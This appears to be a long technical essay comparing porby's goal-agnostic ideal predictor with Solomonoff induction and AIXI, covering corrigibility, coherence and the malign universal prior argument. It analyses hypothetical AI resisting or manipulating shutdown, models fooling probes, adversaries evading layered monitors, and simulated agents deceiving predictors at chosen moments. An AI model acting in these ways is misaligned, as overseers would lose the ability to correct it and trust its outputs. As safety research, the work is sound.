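Suppose an agent prefers state A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The agent can't use its own values to identify which preference is mistaken, because values that could do so would have prevented the cycle.

*One path to coherence* proposes making the agent VNM-coherent without changing its behaviour, by defining its utility function over choices instead of states. The function assigns 1 to choosing A over B, B over C, or C over A, and 0 to the three opposite choices. Taking A over B and turning down A for C are now distinct outcomes, so the agent can value each separately without contradiction. porby calls this conditionalisation and takes the idea from the ideal predictor, which could reproduce the agent's circular choices without being inconsistent itself.

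But the agent can still lose all its money. Suppose it starts with A and 90 dollars, and a trader charges one dollar per swap. The agent swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A again and three dollars less. After thirty rounds it has no money left, even though each of its ninety choices was perfect by its new utility function.

He doesn't expect every agent to become coherent this way. A person's preferences about the world are entangled, and making one cycle conditional might force other preferences to change in ways the person would not endorse. A model trained on prediction already has mostly conditional preferences. porby thinks the simplest way for such a model to become coherent is to make more of its preferences conditional, whereas new preferences about the world would conflict with the many conditional ones it already has. He looked for a way that a model starting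 slightly off the ideal might spiral into pursuing a goal, and found it hard to construct one without outside pressure.

The argument holds only if the process that drives the model towards coherence also favours simple changes. porby thinks most such processes do but offers no proof, and the coherence theorems do not specify how an incoherent agent should change.

As porby acknowledges, the weak point is outside pressure. In a population of competing agents, those that resolve cycles in their preferences in ways that preserve resources will come to control more of the environment. Selection then favours coherent preferences about the world, even if no individual agent has any reason to resolve its cycles that way. A strictly goal agnostic system does nothing to secure its own existence, which makes it attractive but also makes it lose such a competition. Selection can also act on the software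 around a predictor, without changing the network's weights. Developers might try many versions of that software and keep whichever gets the most done, until the combined system is an agent with goals, even though the predictor inside it is unchanged.

AI Impacts likewise argues that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it. Competition between agents, which porby describes, is one way this pressure can arise. If the ideal predictor cannot become more coherent, as he claims, then it has no reason of its own to change, but this is a weaker property than being stable under competition.

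### The five conditions for corrigibility

The most direct safety claim porby draws from this utility function is about shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what utility function would let programmers switch off an agent that maximises it. In their model, a shutdown button determines which of two utility functions applies: one for the agent's ordinary task or one that rewards shutting down.

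Combining the two is surprisingly hard. If an agent expects 10 points from its task and shutting down is worth 2, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, if necessary by doing harm until its programmers step in. Soares and colleagues tried a correction that makes shutting down and continuing equally valuable in expectation. The corrected agent does shut down when someone presses the button, but until then it acts as though nobody ever will. If it were writing software for heavy machinery, it would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button too. If it stood to gain 10 points from a coin landing heads and nothing from tails, it would build a small arm to press the button on tails, because this raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

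*Using predictors in corrigible systems* goes through the 2015 conditions in turn and reaches these results for the ideal predictor:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down when someone presses the button | Passes to the surrounding software |
| 2. Have no incentive to prevent the press | Met |
| 3. Have no incentive to cause the press | Met |
| 4. Build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | Not met |
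| 5. Otherwise maximise the programmers' utility function | Not met |

A utility function with no term for the button is the kind of solution Soares and colleagues hoped for. They argued against penalising an agent for resisting shutdown, since it would still search for ways around the penalty, and compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a system with no incentive to resist. In the 2015 model, the agent has that incentive because shutdown interferes with its task. The predictor avoids this conflict because it has no task, but it fails the fifth condition for the same reason.

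Leaving the first condition to the surrounding software is harder if someone has used the predictor to start dangerous machinery, because a safe shutdown then takes more steps, which porby would use the predictor to work out. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out how hard it is to define a safe shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its machines, but it would have to stay active for days to take the building down. Even with an ideal predictor, the people in charge still have to decide what should happen in such cases.

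An example in the *FAQ* bears on the fourth condition. A user asks for a really good recipe and gets a script that launches a powerful new agent with none of the predictor's properties. porby treats this as an ordinary misunderstood request. His remedy is to use the model's ability to infer what people leave unsaid, since nobody who asks for a recipe wants a new agent. That may well prevent the accident, but it does not meet the condition. *Corrigibility* also requires a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. An ideal predictor would report a broken shutdown button only if its input made such a report a likely continuation.

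A more recent proposal keeps the fifth condition but subordinates it to the others. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi argues that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five conditions across a class of problems that includes opportunities to tamper with the reward. His alternative has five utility functions, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises their sum, weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible within a formal game about an off switch. His impossibility result is no objection to porby's predictor, which does not meet all five conditions. Nayebi's proposal requires designers to specify each value correctly, whereas porby's requires people to build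 something useful around the predictor.

Whether porby's approach works depends on the program that developers build around the predictor. Suppose the program uses the predictor to generate a thousand plans and forecast their results, then carries out the plan that scores highest on the programmers' utility function. That program is an agent pursuing a task, and if its plans can affect the shutdown button, the 2015 problem returns in full. porby wants the outer system to be conventional software that uses the predictor for specific pieces of work and checks the results, without any such search. The ideal predictor makes that design possible but can't prevent anyone from building the agent instead.

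### No reason to hide its workings

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network is computing by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. An agent with a hidden goal and enough understanding of its situation would have a reason to make its activations misleading, but an ideal predictor has no goal that this would serve.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* extends the argument to dangerous output. Suppose the predictor's input leads it to write instructions that look helpful but conceal a harmful purpose. The text deceives its reader, but the network has no preference about whether the deception succeeds. To write such text, the network has to represent the hidden purpose, and an interpretability tool could in principle find that representation. The *FAQ* says that the machinery producing a deceptive character stays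 as transparent as the machinery that predicts chess moves.

That holds only as long as nobody trains the model on its own activations. Suppose developers build a probe, a small program that reads a network's activations and estimates whether the network represents a statement as true, and then reward the network for scoring well on the probe. Training will favour any change that raises the score, including changes that only fool the probe. porby imagines a second network that learns only by predicting the first one's outputs. He is confident that the first would score higher on truthfulness, but that the probe would be more reliable on the second, because the second was never rewarded for scoring well on it.

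A network with billions of weights can be hard to understand even if it has no motive to hide anything.

The same reasoning makes simple monitoring more useful. The *FAQ* suggests running several independent automatic checks on a system's outputs and halting if any of them raises an alarm. Suppose three monitors each miss one bad output in ten. If their misses are independent, only one bad output in a thousand gets past all three. This estimate would be of little use against an adversary, which would search for outputs that all three miss. An ideal predictor does not search for them, so its harmful outputs get past all three only by chance or because the monitors share a blind spot. But if the text it generates is the behaviour of a capable agent that wants to evade the monitors, that agent may do the searching.

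## Solomonoff induction as the formal ideal of prediction

Bayesian updating reweights a list of hypotheses as evidence comes in, but someone has to supply the list and the starting weights. porby's ideal predictor skips this step because porby assumes it already returns the correct distribution for every input. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field now called algorithmic information theory, proposed a list and a set of weights for predicting any sequence. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he based the starting probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print a given sequence. That paper contained few rigorous results, and he published the main theorem in 1978.

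### The universal prior

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. We pick one, call it U, and write its programs as strings of bits. Now suppose we type in a program at random, tossing a coin for each bit. A particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The probability that the machine's output starts with the string x is then

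M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over every program p that makes U print x, whether or not it prints more afterwards. (To avoid counting programs twice, the sum leaves out any program that would still print x with its last bits removed.) To predict whether the next symbol will be a, we divide two such sums:

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x)

This is conditioning applied to programs. It takes the programs whose output fits the data so far and gives the share of their total weight that belongs to those that print *a* next.

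Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) show in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the preference for short programs follows from treating all bit strings of a given length as equally likely, so it needn't be assumed separately. If the strings are 100 bits long and a program needs only the first 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything. The program is therefore run by 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings, which gives it a share of 2⁻¹⁰. A program that needs 20 bits gets a share of 2⁻²⁰. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest, because every program that fits keeps some weight and shorter ones keep more.

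The weights can also go to probability distributions instead of programs. Write K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution ν. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, although according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* it was Solomonoff who introduced the concept, as a step towards his prior. The mixture is then

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

with one term for each distribution. (Strictly, the list includes some distributions that a program can only approximate from below, a technicality that changes nothing here.) M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, which may seem odd, since each program in M prints one fixed output and many distributions in ξ are random. But suppose a three-bit instruction tells the machine to copy out whatever bits follow it. To print a given string of n bits this way takes a program of 3 + n bits, with weight 1/8 × 2⁻ⁿ. A hypothesis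 of weight 1/8 that the data are fair coin tosses would contribute exactly the same amount.

### A mixture small enough to work out

Suppose the shortest programs for "all zeros", "fair coin" and "alternating 01" are 2, 3 and 4 bits long. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. We ignore all other hypotheses and update the weights on an alternating sequence. The middle columns give each hypothesis's share of the total weight.

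| Data so far | All zeros | Fair coin | Alternating 01 | Chance that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| 01 | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 0101 | 0% | 11.1% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| 01010101 | 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The first 1 eliminates "all zeros". The fair coin gave the string 01 a probability of 1/4, so its weight falls to 1/32. The alternating hypothesis predicted both symbols with certainty, so its weight stays at 1/16, twice the coin's, which gives the 2/3 in the third row. After eight symbols, the coin's weight falls to 1/2048.

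If the sequence alternates forever, the mixture's total log loss is 2.81 bits. Two of those bits come from the first 1, when "all zeros" still has the most weight.

The mixture does worse on the sequence 001001001…. The second 0 rules out "alternating 01", and the first 1 rules out "all zeros". From then on the mixture treats the data as coin tosses and loses one bit per symbol, however long the pattern lasts. Solomonoff's full sum contains a short program for this pattern too.

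Giving positive weight to a hypothesis like "all zeros" also solves a problem with Laplace's older method. Laplace treated every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, which implies that after n successes in a row the next trial succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that this rule gives k further successes a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls to zero as k grows. Someone who follows the rule therefore gives zero probability to the claim that every raven is black, however many black ravens they have seen. Under the universal prior, evidence can confirm the claim because a short program can output an endless run of successes, which gives the claim positive weight from the start.

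### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the true source of the data, and suppose that some program computes its probabilities. Then μ is one of the distributions in the sum that defines ξ. The other terms are never negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

for every string x. This property is called dominance, and the theorem follows from it in two steps. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

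The left side is Solomonoff's total log loss on x, and −log₂ μ(x) is the total loss of a forecaster who knew the source from the start. The expected excess loss over strings drawn from μ is therefore at most K(μ) bits, for data of any length. The expected excess at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Because these terms sum to at most K(μ), they must shrink towards zero. Using M in place of ξ adds a constant to the bound.

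Solomonoff's 1978 version bounded the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities, as Hutter recounts in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

If a 1,000-bit (125-byte) program can compute a source's probabilities, the Solomonoff predictor's total log loss over the entire future is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of a forecaster that knows those probabilities. Over a million symbols, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per symbol. The expected excess can be larger than a tenth of a bit at no more than about 10,000 positions. If the source is deterministic, the informed forecaster loses nothing, so the predictor's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most about 1,000 times.

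No other method could do much better on sources of this size. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences that start with an arbitrary block of 1,000 bits and continue with zeros forever, and every predictor loses at least 1,000 bits on average over them. Hutter also shows that replacing the universal prior with any other prior that a short program can compute would improve the bound by at most a constant.

The theorem limits the total loss but not when the losses occur. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, Solomonoff's predictor gives a zero a slightly higher probability after a million ones in a row than after 982,093, even though it has seen more evidence for "all ones". The number one million has a short description, so "print a million ones, then a zero" is a short program, whereas 982,093 has to be written out in full. Both probabilities are tiny, and the probabilities of a zero at each step add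 up to a finite amount over the whole sequence of ones.

### Incomputability and the computable source

No program can compute M exactly, because we would have to know which programs eventually print x, and no general method can tell a program that prints x after a very long time from one that never does. We can still approximate M from below by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−length) each time one of them prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but we never learn how far below it we are. Predictions are harder to approximate, as a commenter on *New intro textbook on AIXI* notes. A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and because the estimates of both can keep rising, the estimated ratio can go up or down.

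Any predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable sequence, as Solomonoff induction does, must be incomputable. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it, reads its prediction for the next bit, and prints whichever bit it rated less likely. The program's output is a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

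In a 2009 abstract, reproduced in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff holds that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical use, and elsewhere he described his method as a gold standard for induction. Practical methods consider fewer hypotheses. In the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) use context tree weighting, which quickly computes an exact average over models that use only the last few symbols.

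The theorem also assumes that the source is computable. The source may still be random, since a program can compute a fair coin's probabilities even though it cannot compute the tosses. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the assumption very weak, because every physical system we know of is computable in this sense.

Part of the guarantee holds even if the true source is uncomputable. The inequality between the two losses holds for each individual string, and we can replace μ with any computable predictor ν. Solomonoff's predictor therefore loses at most K(ν) bits more than ν, whatever produced the data. Its predictions may never converge to an uncomputable source, but apart from that fixed number of bits, they do at least as well as the best computable predictor.

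### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a 500-bit compiler lets another universal machine, V, run any program written for U. Any program for U then needs at most 500 extra bits on V, and the bound for the 1,000-bit source rises to at most 1,500. This result is called the invariance theorem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take it to mean that prediction works on any universal machine.

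In the toy mixture, on a machine where "alternating 01" needs 20 bits instead of 4, its share after eight symbols is 0.2% instead of 99.2%. It reaches 99.2% after 24 symbols, so a program that is 16 bits longer requires 16 more symbols of data to reach the same share.

But a compiler can be arbitrarily long. For any string, however complicated, some universal machine has it built in and prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter set such machines aside as unnatural but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept only machines with a short compiler on an agreed reference machine, but none has been agreed on, and choosing one raises the same question. Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the stationary distribution he needed does not exist.

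How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Hutter uses "a constant of reasonable size" for numbers like 100, and perhaps even 2³⁰. A constant of 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, makes no difference in the limit, but it would make the guarantee useless for a sequence of a million binary symbols. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol has a total loss of only a million bits on that sequence.

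### What AIXI adds

Someone can use a prediction to make a decision without influencing what happens next. Suppose a man decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and each decision gives him a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the weather. Hutter proves that decisions based on the mixture lead to little more total loss than decisions based on the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit source, if using the true probabilities led to a total loss of a million, using the mixture would add less than 8%. The man prefers to stay dry, but he doesn't need to plan. His umbrella has no effect on tomorrow's weather, so he does best by treating each morning separately.

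AIXI is Hutter's model of an agent whose actions do affect what it observes. His 2005 textbook *Universal Artificial Intelligence* builds up to it from sequence prediction. At each step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. If m is the last step the agent cares about, it chooses

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−length(q))

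The max and Σ operators before the square bracket alternate. Each max picks the best action at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the percepts that might follow. The final sum, after the bracket, runs over every program q that would produce that sequence of percepts from the agent's actions. It is Solomonoff's sum with actions as an extra input, and it gives the probability of each future under each plan. The rest of the formula is used to choose actions. If one door gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing now but 1 at every later step, the final sum predicts the rewards from each door and the max operators select the second.

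*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, because a computer can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may simply be optimal induction combined with optimal decision-making. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act), and want their Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two. In those terms, Solomonoff induction corresponds to intelligence, and AIXI adds goal-directedness and affordances.

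Leike and Hutter show that once an agent chooses actions, the choice of universal mixture can keep it following any given computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves exactly as the universal mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Their new mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior, gives weight 0.5 to this punishing environment and, for example, 0.05 to ξ itself. An agent that deviates expects no reward from the punishing environment and at most 1 per step from ξ, for a weighted average below 0.1. AIXI therefore follows the policy whenever the policy's expected reward per step is above 0.1. Because it never deviates, it never sees evidence against the punishing environment, and the relative weights of the two environments don't change.

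The new mixture predicts nearly as well as the old one. It contains ξ with weight 0.05, so by dominance its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most 4.3 bits over any amount of data. But the same change can keep an agent following a bad policy forever. A predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts and can test every hypothesis against every symbol, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI therefore has no invariance theorem, and Leike and Hutter conclude that its intelligence depends on the choice of machine.

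They also apply the result to prediction. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. With a one-step horizon, though, AIXI succeeds, because it considers only the next reward and so threats about later rewards can't affect its choice. In that case it behaves much like a predictor, and its success matches the earlier finding that a predictor gains by steering only if it gets credit for later steps.

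### The two ideals side by side

In the *FAQ*, porby refers to Bayesian inference in general. Comparing the ideal predictor with Solomonoff induction, a specific form of Bayesian inference, is an interpretation of the two definitions.

| | Solomonoff induction | Ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prior | Program length on a chosen machine | Training data |
| Computation | Infinite; computers can only approach it | Not specified |
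| Data | One sequence, from its first symbol | A training distribution that leaves out no input |
| Influence on the world | None in the formalism | Possible, with neutrality stipulated |
| Goal agnosticism | Preference clause follows from the formula; rarity clause open | Follows from accuracy where answers are fixed; otherwise stipulated |

The difference in priors is smaller than it looks. Hutter describes turning the universal prior into a personal one by conditioning it on everything a person has experienced, then using the result as the prior for the next problem. Training plays a similar role for a language model. Given 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and no other data, Solomonoff's predictor would favour 32, because doubling is a short program. A predictor trained on mathematics books would also put some weight on 31, the next term in a well-known puzzle about cutting up a circle. Solomonoff's predictor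 would too if it were first conditioned on the same books.

The ideal predictor is closer to the informed forecaster of the convergence theorem than to Solomonoff's predictor, because it already has the true distribution μ. Solomonoff's predictor has to learn μ, and its total excess loss from doing so is at most K(μ) bits. If the source of a training set had a complexity of ten billion bits (a made-up figure), the average excess over ten trillion tokens would be at most a thousandth of a bit per token. On this reading, porby assumes the learning is over, and Solomonoff's theorem shows how much data a perfect learner would need.

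The two differ more on strange inputs. The convergence theorem, like proper scoring, guarantees nothing about inputs that the source never produces. Porby closes this gap by assumption. Solomonoff's predictor still gives a definite answer for such inputs, based on the shortest programs that fit everything so far, but the answer may be wrong.

porby's assumption that the training distribution is "effectively universal" also asks for less than it may seem to. A single computable distribution can give every possible input some probability, and a computer can then in principle work out all of its predictions. Solomonoff's predictor has to succeed on every computable *source*, which no computer can do. So an ideal predictor could be computable, even though Solomonoff induction is not.

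Solomonoff's formalism needs no assumption about whether predictions influence what they predict, because the probability of the next symbol may depend on the earlier symbols but not on the predictions made about them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts agents that stand outside their environment in this way with agents that are physically part of it. Because porby's predictor is meant to be built and used, porby adds an assumption of neutrality.

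Goal agnosticism follows more directly from Solomonoff's definition than from porby's, though only in part. M satisfies the preference clause by construction, because it is a fixed mapping from strings to probabilities, with a formula so short that a description in terms of preferences about the world could hardly be simpler. Whether M satisfies the rarity clause is less certain. With an empty input, a random sample of M's behaviour is by definition the output of a random program. If the shortest program that behaves like a dangerous optimiser has L bits, the chance of drawing such behaviour is at least 2^(−L). For that chance to be as small as porby requires, L would have to be at least a few hundred bits, and nobody knows the value of L.

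porby's weaker test for an ideal predictor allows errors as long as they serve no goal. Solomonoff's predictor makes errors until the data have eliminated the wrong programs, and those programs determine which way the errors lean. In the toy mixture the early errors lean towards zeros, which serves nobody. But the full sum includes every program, and a program that simulates a world with intelligent inhabitants might produce errors that serve *their* goals.

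## Whether the universal prior contains hypotheses with goals

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because intelligent beings simulated by programs in Solomonoff's sum might gain control over predictions that people in other worlds make with it. Mark Xu (2020) expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

According to one argument, the universal prior contains hypotheses with goals because a short program can contain a world with reasoning agents. Some of those agents would want to influence anyone who uses the prior to make decisions. They could work out which sequences such people are trying to predict, and predict them well. Their program could then carry more weight than the honest hypothesis. The honest hypothesis is the program that generates the data in the way we would expect, for instance by simulating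 our universe and reading the output of one camera in it. The agents could then give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it.

### Worlds inside short programs

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu estimates that the most compact known program for its rules contains about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 square, which takes 8 bytes, and 2 more could specify which cell to read and how often. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes and gives 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The size of the starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate. Xu's evidence is that a ten-cell pattern can grow forever and that a twelve-cell pattern in a related game copies itself, but neither pattern is close to being life.

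Solomonoff induction weights programs only by their length, so running time doesn't affect a program's weight. A 16-byte program that simulates billions of years before producing its first useful output has the same weight as a 16-byte program that produces it immediately.

It is less obvious why the shortest program for our data would simulate somebody else's world. Xu's analogy is an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to spell out exec at ten times its normal length and put everything else in quotes. If the new language had a security feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

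Suppose we want to predict what a woman will type next. A program could simulate her and her room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe may be the simplest of these to specify because its starting conditions are simpler than the Earth's, but the program must also pick out her typing from everything else that happens, which takes many bits. A fourth program simulates a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and display what she types. The inhabitants pick out her typing, so the program doesn't need instructions for doing so, but they can also display something else.

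### Reaching the people who use the prior

Christiano retold the story about five years later, in the comments under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilisation discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states could generate all of its physics. It has simulated vast numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. It therefore suspects that it exists inside a calculation someone is running in another world, which may matter more than its own. Trying to influence that world need not take many resources. If there is only a 1% chance that the civilisation tries, the corresponding hypothesis loses about 7 bits of weight.

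The civilisation can have influence only if it controls the part of its world that the program reads out. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 for every hour in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its output by moving iron, but the program is long, so it has very little weight in the prior. A civilisation seeking influence would look for places that a short program could read and write its message in many of them.

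Christiano's critic in those comments objected that the inhabitants can't observe the output rule. Even if they knew everything about their own physics, they couldn't find out which events the machine prints. Their guesses could be no better than the true distribution over output rules, and the odds would be too poor for sensible agents to spend resources on guessing. Christiano agreed that any particular guess will probably be wrong but replied that the honest hypothesis has the same problem. If our physics were the Game of Life, a file on a hard drive would be a meaningless scatter of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need a great deal of extra code to read it. A civilisation that knew its physics would only have to make its data easier to read than our camera's, and it could put that data somewhere far easier to find, such as in the most energetic events in the universe.

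I find Christiano's answer convincing about relative weight, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would make the attempt, and he named motivation as his main uncertainty. Rival civilisations might also push the same prediction in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Xu replies that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each expects a hundredth of the gains. Xu also raises the stranger possibility that everybody works out that the prior is malign and nobody uses it for decisions, which leaves nothing to influence.

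### Counting the bits

Every extra bit in a program halves its weight, so whether a hypothesis with goals outweighs the honest one depends on the difference between their total lengths. Xu points out that a user would have fed in at least a million bytes of data before an important decision, which makes the 1,000 bytes needed to specify a world seem small, but the honest hypothesis has to account for the same data.

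The attackers' main advantage is that they can ignore data streams nobody cares about. In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's argument, one participant supposed that one string in a quadrillion is important enough to influence. Attackers who choose at random among only the important strings give each one a quadrillion times the probability it would have if they chose among all strings, an advantage of log₂ 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits. Another participant doubted this advantage, arguing that if predicting a certain stream is commonly useful, there should be a simple reason for that, and the reason should provide a short way to generate the stream without any agents. The first replied that a camera that guides a robot's decisions is more important than any other spot on Earth but no simpler to specify.

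The reply establishes that importance and simplicity can come apart. It leaves open a different rival to the attackers, a program with no agents in it that searches possible worlds for important data streams and picks one. Such a program gets the same 50-bit saving, and pays for it with however many bits it takes to define "important". The critic under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* compared the two, stressing how uncertain the figures were:

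| What the program must specify | Best guess, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the attackers | 96 | |
| Direct search for important data streams | 30 | 18–100 |

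On these guesses the attackers are 66 bits behind, so they have less than one part in 10¹⁹ of the direct program's weight. Christiano thought the first three rows should be replaced by a single program that searches possible worlds for whatever signal a civilisation could most easily create. He was confident that this would be at least as simple as a search for important predictions. If the two searches take the same number of bits, the attackers are only 20 bits behind, because of the two decisions. This is equivalent to one civilisation in a million trying to influence the prior, a figure Christiano found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". He also thought that a program looking for deliberate signals could largely skip the fourth row, which would reduce the gap to 5 bits and give the attackers about 3% of the combined weight. If their signal is also simpler to find than an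 important prediction, as he believed, they could outweigh the direct program.

The two of them changed the answer by about 60 bits just by describing the same events differently, and neither derived any of the figures from an actual program. A reader who reviewed Xu's post similarly complained that nobody in the debate had estimated how many civilisations could try this or how many users they would have to share.

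Cole Wyeth (2025), who had been sceptical, simplified the comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai in which Predictoria, the world that uses the prior, and Adversaria, the attackers' world, have the same laws of physics. The honest hypothesis consists of those laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. Each rival consists of the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to one of Adversaria's simulations of Predictoria. If the pointers are about equally long and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the rivals' combined weight is about a trillion times that of the honest hypothesis, a lead of about 40 bits.

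Wyeth does not accept that the number of simulations helps the attackers so much, but he does think they need fewer bits for the pointer. Solomonoff's formalism does not assume that its data come from a computer or a robot. They could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to place its sensors on something intelligent. Adversaria simulates only the viewpoints of decision-makers, which makes most of those bits unnecessary. Wyeth thinks it is unclear whether this saves enough bits to offset those needed to describe Adversaria.

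### What the convergence bound leaves open

Over any amount of data, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of the honest hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits. Another reviewer of Xu's post concluded that enough data must therefore remove the problem, because agents who use their predictions to gain influence have to predict worse than the honest hypothesis and so lose their weight.

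An attacking program loses weight relative to the honest one only after it deviates. Suppose it starts with a 10-bit advantage, or 1,024 times the honest program's weight, and both predict the first million symbols perfectly. The ratio of their weights is then unchanged. If the attacking program now puts all of its probability on a false symbol, the combined prediction gives the true symbol a probability of 1/1025. The predictor loses about 10 bits, which is within the bound, and the attacking program is eliminated, leaving the honest one to determine later predictions.

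Several attacking programs that are jointly 10 bits ahead could take turns causing errors. Each time the true symbol gets a probability of one half or less, the predictor loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most ten times. The bound therefore rules out daily errors of this kind but still allows ten, at times the attackers choose. Hutter describes Solomonoff's model as having strong bounds on total error but weak ones at any single moment. His bound for decisions has the same limitation. The largest loss it allows for a single decision is 1. If that represents handing a laboratory to a hostile civilisation, ordinary mistakes have losses close to 0, and a small total loss could still include that catastrophe.

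Xu argues that the attackers' program contains a world whose inhabitants work out for themselves when to lie, so the program doesn't include an instruction to lie at a particular step. Xu is replying to the natural objection that "predict honestly, then lie at step 1,000,001" is a longer program than "predict honestly".

Wyeth offers a better reason to expect the danger to fade. The attackers' hypothesis needs many bits to specify when they intervene, unless the important moment they choose has a short description. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits, so such moments must become rare over time. But the description lengths grow very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that Adversaria might influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

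A program loses no weight for false predictions that are never checked. For example, if a government asks what would happen under each of two policies and adopts the one with the better forecast, nobody ever finds out whether the other forecast was true. One commenter under Xu's post proposed that malign agents could always save their lies for important decisions that produce no feedback. He agreed that the malignity of the prior isn't important if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a bad one. Another commenter, under Wyeth's post, offered perhaps 400 dollars for an explanation of how error bounds could rule out such agents.

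The choice of machine doesn't offer much protection either. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulates. Until they do, attackers benefit if a user's machine happens to give the attackers' world a short program. Xu suggests choosing the machine according to very precise historical data, so that attackers would have to simulate that history in detail before they knew which users to target.

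### Whether the attackers could know enough

The universal prior is uncomputable and the attackers live inside a program, so nostalgebraist (2024) concludes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the attackers can neither calculate the prior nor simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a computable approximation, and nostalgebraist sees two difficulties with that.

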